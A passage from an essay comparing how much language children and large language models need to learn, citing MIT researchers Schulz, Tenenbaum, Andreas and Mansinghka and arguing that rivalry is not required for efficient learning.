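*What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2025) describes a talk in which Laura Schulz, a psychologist at MIT, likened GPT-4's training data to the population of Tokyo and a child's to the people in a lecture room. A rough calculation for DeepSeek's model gives an even larger gap. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears 73 million in ten years. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, the model learned from about 11 trillion words, or roughly 150,000 times as many. This understates the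 child's data, because it leaves out everything she sees and touches, but she still needs far less language than the model.

So children must have something that language models lack. A defender of conflict can suggest that it is rivalry, either in children's own lives or in their evolution, but the researchers at the MIT event suggested other things. Schulz emphasised that babies choose what to look at and soon pursue goals of their own. Children also ask questions, interpret gestures and adapt what they say to what the listener knows, and they can practise all of this well with a patient grandmother. Children without siblings learn no more slowly than children with them, which is evidence against rivalry at home as the explanation.

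Evolution is a more plausible source of the difference. Josh Tenenbaum, who studies human and machine learning at MIT, argued that people are intelligent from the start and build on that. His colleague Jacob Andreas thinks babies' head start comes from the general reasoning and learning problems that living things have faced throughout their history, and has very little to do with language. Some of those problems involved rivals and predators, but others involved finding food, keeping warm and remembering the way home.

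It might therefore be fairer to compare all of a model's pretraining with human evolution plus a child's upbringing. After pretraining and further training, Astra could learn the rules of a new game in fewer actions than most human testers. Its training had already drawn on an enormous amount of data, as had the evolution of the testers' ancestors.

A learner that needs more data can still reach the same ability. A man who takes 400 driving lessons to pass his test has learned to drive, even if his sister needed 20. The data gap could show that rivals, or anything else in human history, make learning more efficient, but it could not show that learning requires them.

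Engineers may also be able to supply a head start directly. A team led by Vikash Mansinghka at MIT built a system that infers people's goals and beliefs from their actions, partly using a built-in model of how agents plan. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time on tasks based on infants' common sense. Those tasks are very simple, but a machine can evidently have some of what babies inherit without repeating their ancestors' struggles.
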